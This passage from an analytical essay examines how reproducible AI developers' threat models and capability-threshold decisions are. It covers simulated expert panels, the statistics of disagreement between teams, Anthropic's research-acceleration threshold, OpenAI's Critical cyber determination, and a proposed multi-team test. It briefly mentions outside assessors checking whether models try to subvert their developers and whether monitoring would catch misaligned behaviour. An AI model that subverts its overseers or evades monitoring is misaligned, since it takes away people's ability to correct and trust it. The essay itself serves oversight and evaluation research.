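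SaferAI ran several checks on an earlier version of the method. Its estimates rose with the difficulty of the puzzles and changed in a sensible direction when the researchers altered the attacker's skill or the company's defences. Using two different benchmarks to describe the same AI models produced uplift estimates within 3.6 percentage points of each other. Murray and colleagues conclude that the estimator is internally consistent, but these checks would not detect an estimator that is consistently wrong.

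In another check, the simulated experts closely matched one of two groups of human experts in both their estimates and their reasoning. If these were the groups from the March workshop, as seems likely, the simulated experts disagreed with the other group. Like group B, they doubted that hacking puzzles show much about real attacks. A developer who used the simulated experts instead of a human panel would have taken group B's side in an unresolved dispute, perhaps without knowing about group A.

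The simulated experts also sometimes made the mistake of expecting less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt said that it could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts' estimates rose more steadily with task difficulty, but these experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give rising answers.

In two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the model's estimates implied that existing AI would make attacks less harmful. This came partly from an argument that current tools would hinder attackers and partly from the shape of the ranges. For quantities, the method calculates the average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value, and the highest value, then dividing by six. Suppose the most likely number of attackers is 10 at baseline, with limits of 1 and 40. The average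 is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6, or 13.5. If the simulated experts keep the most likely value at 10 but narrow the limits to 7 and 13, the average falls to 10. The expected number of attackers is then about a quarter lower, although nobody has given a reason to expect fewer.

### Why simulated experts are not independent

Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have agreed so closely because their characters were too similar. All five answers came from the same language model. If its training data contains an outdated figure for the number of ransomware gangs, a simulated malware analyst and a simulated intelligence analyst are both likely to start from it.

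Statisticians can express the problem as an effective number of experts. If the errors of *n* experts have an average pairwise correlation of *r*, averaging their answers reduces random error only as much as averaging the answers of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts would. The table uses invented correlations.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number among 5 experts | Effective number among 50 experts |
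|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the errors of characters played by a language model have a correlation of 0.8, adding 45 more characters makes almost no difference. Human experts who read the same reports and attend the same conferences also share errors, so nine of them provide less information than nine independent experts would. But they have worked on different cases, and some know things that aren't in a language model's training data.

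The simulated experts' answers also differed partly because the organisers wrote a bias into each character's description. The defensive specialist, for example, was told to make conservative estimates of attackers' abilities, and the compliance officer was told to be averse to risk. Stronger or weaker biases could have produced more or less disagreement, so the spread of the answers is poor evidence of how uncertain the question is. A second round did not noticeably improve the simulated experts' estimates, whereas human panels usually improve somewhat after one.

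The characters in the simulated panel disagreed little, but each reported uncertainty, so the panel's final estimate was still far from precise. For ransomware attacks that use existing AI against small firms, the 90% range for yearly damage was about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

Running the same model again with the same prompts tests repeatability. A test of reproducibility would need separate teams to write their own prompts and use models from different developers, and ideally to choose their own scenarios and steps. If the estimates still agreed, they would be more convincing, although some of the agreement could arise because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

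Language models influence threat models before anyone estimates a number, because they help to write some of the material on which human panels base their answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped to write the puzzle descriptions that participants read in March, and one of Cybench's creators then reviewed the descriptions. For the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues used a Gemini research tool to help list the ways attackers avoid detection.

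Automation could make lists of threats more repeatable without making them more complete. The automated STRIDE tool that Aviv and colleagues tried missed a third of their payment threats. A tool that follows fixed rules will miss the same threats every time, so two developers who used it would produce the same incomplete list.

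## What disagreement between analysts does to a threshold decision

A threshold turns a risk estimate into a yes-or-no decision. Two teams whose estimates differ tenfold will make the same decision if both estimates are below the threshold, but even a small difference will lead to opposite decisions if the threshold falls between the estimates.

### A simple model

Suppose many competent teams estimate the yearly damage from misuse of one AI model. Their typical estimate is $32 million, and the framework requires stronger safeguards at $100 million. Risk estimates tend to differ by factors rather than fixed amounts, so we use base-10 logarithms, where a difference of 1 means a factor of ten. On this scale, the threshold is a distance *d* = 0.5 above the typical estimate. Assume the logarithms of the teams' estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*.

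The share of teams that put the risk below the threshold is *F*, the normal distribution function at *d*/*s*. Two teams disagree if one puts the risk below the threshold and the other puts it above, which happens with probability 2*F*(1 − *F*).

If *s* is 1, about two-thirds of teams are within a factor of ten of the typical estimate, *F* is 69%, and two teams split 43% of the time. If *s* is 0.3, about two-thirds are within a factor of two, and two teams split 9% of the time.

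A developer might replace each team with a panel of nine experts and average the logarithms of their answers. If the experts' errors are independent, averaging cuts a spread of 1 to 0.33, and the chance of a split falls from 43% to 12%. But the members of a panel share a brief, a model structure and a facilitator, and averaging can't remove the errors they share. If 30% of the variance comes from these shared errors, the spread is √(0.3 + 0.7/9), or 0.61, and two panels split 33% of the time. Even panels of unlimited size would split 30% of the time.

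| Who estimates | Spread | Split if the threshold is 1.3 times the typical estimate | 3.2 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single teams that differ widely | 1 | 50% | 43% | 27% |
| Single teams that differ little | 0.3 | 47% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Panels of nine, all variation individual | 0.33 | 47% | 12% | 0.3% |
| Panels of nine, 30% of variance shared | 0.61 | 49% | 33% | 10% |

These numbers are illustrative. The ratios between the ammonia teams' accident frequencies correspond to spreads of roughly 0.4 to 1.8, but nobody appears to have measured the spread for frontier AI threat models.

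A framework also has more than one threshold. If a company tracks three kinds of risk and two teams have an independent 9% chance of reaching different decisions on each, they have a 25% chance of differing on at least one. If the chance is 43% on each, the chance of differing on at least one rises to 81%.

### A company close to the line

In the table, a narrower spread hardly helps when the risk is close to the threshold. Anthropic was in roughly that position with its automated research threshold in 2026. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause.

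In August Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

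In its published review of that report, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

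Some of these judgments concern different months. But 1.97 and 2 are less than 0.01 apart on the logarithmic scale, so even teams that agreed to within about 7% would reach opposite conclusions almost half the time.

METR's own calculations varied far more than that in a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had deep access to Anthropic's internal data. The study's main analysis of benchmark scores put progress since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier pace. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Using other evidence too, most of the team settled on roughly twice the earlier pace. The team said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

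The choice of data also matters. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An analyst with data on only the public models could have argued for a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

Analysts also have to measure the same thing. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra argues that 12 and 2 may be compatible:

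- Computing power also drives progress, and AI has not sped that up. Doubling overall progress would therefore require research ideas to arrive two to three times as fast.
- Ideas need experiments as well as researchers. If both matter about equally, researchers' work would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
- New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which might push the figure to about ten.

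This depends on rough assumptions, but it means one analyst could report a tenfold speedup and another a twofold speedup without disagreeing about anything.

Teams can also reach the same verdict on a threshold for different reasons, which a comparison of verdicts alone would miss. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, accepted the conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but not the argument for it. It objected to a small staff survey with coarse response options, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

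### What the calculation leaves out

The model assumes that both teams are estimating the same risk. A scenario that nobody lists gets no threshold and no test. Suppose half of all teams would think of a certain attack, and every team that did would rate its risk above the threshold. Two independent teams would then reach different conclusions half the time because only one listed the attack, even though they don't disagree about any numbers. A quarter of the time, neither would list it, and the developer would see two teams agree that the AI model is safe.

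METR found an omission of this kind in the February report. Anthropic's argument concentrated on AI fully automating research, and METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before then. By the autumn, the debate was about this partial speedup. An outside reviewer with less experience of measuring AI research might have missed this pathway.

The calculation also assumes a numerical threshold that everyone reads the same way. Developers' frameworks mostly use words such as "significantly", which hide numerical disagreement. Two analysts can both report that a model does not significantly help attackers even if one thinks it raises the risk by 10% and the other thinks it doubles the risk.

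Vague wording can also create splits. Suppose the teams' estimates have a spread of 0.3, and the thresholds they take "significantly" to mean have a spread of 0.5. The combined spread is √(0.3² + 0.5²), or 0.58, which raises the chance of a split in the first example from 9% to 31%.

Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative, even if uncertain, so that developers know when they are getting close. The dispute over Anthropic's factor of two supports this argument, because readers could not have seen how close the estimates were to the threshold if it had been defined only as "dramatically accelerated progress", Anthropic's name for it. But analysts can still disagree about how to measure progress towards a quantitative threshold. METR (2026) found that the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's standard set of software tasks depended heavily on METR's own analytical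 choices.

### Thresholds as early triggers

Developers can reply that a threshold is meant to be a warning rather than a measurement. If models reach the threshold well before they become dangerous, a small error in judging when one has reached it doesn't matter much. METR's view of the August report fits this defence, since METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold and still considered the risk low.

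The defence works if the safety margin is large compared with the spread. Suppose real danger begins at ten times the threshold, and a model has just reached that point. If the teams' estimates are right on average and have a spread of 0.3, fewer than one team in 1,000 will put the model below the threshold. If the spread is 1, 16% of teams will. A developer with a single team cannot tell how large the spread is.

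Developers can also act before they are sure. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not confirmed this. In December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*).

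OpenAI did the same for its Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that on August 7, 2026, the company determined that Astra may have Critical cyber capability. It then required monitoring whenever the model used tools. In September it announced that Astra had reached Critical, so waiting for proof would have delayed this protection by several weeks.

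However, precautions can use computing power and delay training, which gives a company a motive to conclude that it can rule out having crossed a threshold. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, and put its largest planned run on hold.

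Precaution also makes teams agree only if the margin is so wide that nearly all of them add safeguards. Suppose every team adds safeguards unless its estimate is at least ten times below the threshold. In the first example, this moves the effective line from 0.5 above the typical estimate to 0.5 below it. With a spread of 1, the share of teams that add safeguards rises from 31% to 69%, but two teams still reach different decisions 43% of the time. A hundredfold margin would lower that to 12%, because 93% of teams would then add safeguards. The tenfold margin still makes developers more careful, which may be what matters most.

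The "cannot rule out" standard doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, and companies may not apply it evenly. In its private report, Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup exceeded two. That seems enough to treat the threshold as crossed by the standard Anthropic had used for Claude Opus 4, but in the public version it said "not yet". Anthropic could fairly answer that the risk was low anyway, but that is an argument about whether the threshold is in the right place, and readers of the public report could not weigh it without knowing how uncertain the estimate was.

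### Shared scenarios or independent analyses

Giving every developer the same scenarios is a more direct way to get agreement. Some companies have little in place. Jackson and colleagues found that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk in their frameworks without specifying thresholds, and that xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests. They also note that no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds exists, although governments called for one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

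Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments agree on compatible evaluation specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and hold joint testing exercises. One country could then accept another's assessment where the methods are equivalent. Microsoft also wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, partly because governments hold sensitive data that companies lack. That data could help with some of the least certain estimates in a threat model, such as how many capable attackers exist. Microsoft develops AI models, so it would benefit from facing one set of tests instead of several.

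Governments could publish a hazard scale that defines each level of harm by the number of deaths or amount of damage. This would remove differences like the one between OpenAI's two definitions of severe harm. It wouldn't resolve disagreements like those among SaferAI's experts about how likely a harm is or how much an AI model contributes to it.

The danger is that every team then makes the same error. Suppose a model is over the threshold, but the usual analysis puts it at about a third of the threshold. The table shows how many teams would catch the error.

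| Spread between teams | One team puts the model over the line | At least one of five independent teams does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 22% |

Narrowing the spread from 1 to 0.3 reduces splits from 43% to 9%, but it also makes it much more likely that all five teams are wrong together. If the usual analysis is right, the narrower spread is better, because teams that differ widely will raise more false alarms. Shared scenarios are therefore probably a good choice for well-understood attacks but a poor one for new attacks.

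A reasonable compromise is to use an official list of shared scenarios as a minimum. Each developer would write its own list before seeing the official one, then analyse every scenario on both. Regulators could add the best new entries to the official list and use the number of new entries each year to roughly estimate how incomplete it still was. This takes more work than using a fixed list, and somebody has to decide which additions deserve a full analysis.

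OpenAI has adopted one form of internal challenge. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 卜 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines call for a member of another team to look for flaws in the argument, assess the risk independently and write a dissent report. The training team has to respond, and then senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.

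The dissenter's separate risk assessment is valuable, but it is not blind because the dissenter has already read the training team's case. Vetoes make a company stricter without making its decisions more reproducible. If three reviewers made independent estimates in the first example with a spread of 1, at least one would object 67% of the time, compared with 31% for a single reviewer. Two companies with such committees would still reach different decisions 44% of the time.

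### Who relies on these judgments now

Until recently, a threat model mainly informed its developer's own decisions, but outsiders now have to check those decisions or act on them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others.

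On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to test its monitoring again.
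- Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

This division of labour covers more ground than four copies of one assessment would. But if only one organisation answers each question, nobody learns whether another would have answered differently. The developer also influences which questions are asked. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. METR will at least set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

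The assessors' terms also make their work hard to repeat. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. It says that OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, and that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Transluce has editorial control, takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

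Secrecy remains a problem even when reviewers get more access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of research, to avoid helping competitors speed up. METR could publish its conclusions and say where the gaps were, but outside analysts cannot check whether they would have reached the same conclusions. Even METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen the evidence were very unsure how to interpret it.

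In September 2026 Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its framework, but it is harder to judge whether the company's threat model was any good, and two auditors may well disagree about that.

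California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the news site TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to write scenarios for each systemic risk, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its likelihood and severity.

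A developer can meet such duties with one team's threat model. OpenAI uses the same governance framework for the Californian and European rules. This avoids duplicate work, but a scenario missing from the threat model behind the framework would also be missing from what the company reports to both authorities.

### A direct test

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applied one exercise, designed to be repeated, to several developers. Using the same exercise makes the companies easier to compare, but any blind spot of METR's would affect all the results. A test of reproducibility needs several teams to assess one developer's model.

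Each team would get the same access to the model and the same dossier, containing the model's test results, a description of its safeguards and the release plan. The teams would work separately and submit their answers at each stage before seeing anything new.

| Stage | What the teams receive | What they produce | What the organisers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Free lists | The dossier | Scenarios, with reasons for those they rejected | Overlap, for all scenarios and for the most severe ones |
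| 2. Common scenarios | Six scenarios chosen from the combined lists | Pathways, estimates and a threshold decision | Overlap of pathways, spread of estimates, share of pairs that split |
| 3. Common data | Agreed baselines, attacker descriptions and definitions | Revised estimates and decisions | The same, compared with stage 2 |

Each team should write its own list before seeing the six common scenarios, because seeing them first would prompt its answers. At least two of the six should be scenarios that only one team listed, so that the organisers can learn whether the other teams forgot them or would have dismissed them. Two people who don't know which team wrote which entry should match the lists separately, because generous matching can easily double the overlap.

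The change between stages would show where the disagreement comes from. If the standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.6 once the teams had common data, the variance would fall to 0.36, and missing or differing data would seem to explain about 64% of the original variance. But people also revise their estimates when they think again, and the Great Barrier Reef trial could not separate this effect from that of discussion. Some teams should therefore first repeat their estimates without the common data, as a control.

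Every member should write down a private estimate before the team discusses a scenario. The organisers could then separate variation between individuals from variation between teams. The relative size of the two largely determines whether bigger panels would help. Three or four facilitators should each run several teams, to see whether teams with the same facilitator reach similar results.

A handful of teams would be too few to estimate the spread well. If eight teams produced a measured spread of 1, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2. With twelve teams, the upper end would fall to about 1.7, and there would be 66 pairs of teams to compare. If eight of the twelve put the model below the threshold and four put it above, 32 of those pairs, or 48%, would disagree.

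Twelve three-person teams working for three weeks would need about 25 person-months. That is close to the size of the pilot in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which places six people at OpenAI for four months. Finding 36 qualified people who have not already worked together would be harder than paying them. The teams should include government institutes, outside assessors and staff from rival developers, and each participant should list the frameworks they have read.

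Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle here than in an ordinary assessment. The teams could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, and the organisers could publish the overlap, the spread and the number of splits without revealing any scenario or test result. Cyberattacks would be a sensible first subject, because biological scenarios are dangerous to circulate among twelve teams.

The test would measure agreement, not accuracy. To learn something about accuracy, the organisers could add a second dossier about a model released two or three years earlier, leaving out everything learned about it since. Some participants would remember what happened, but the organisers could still check whether the teams listed the kinds of misuse that investigators later found, and whether teams that agreed with one another were more likely to be right.
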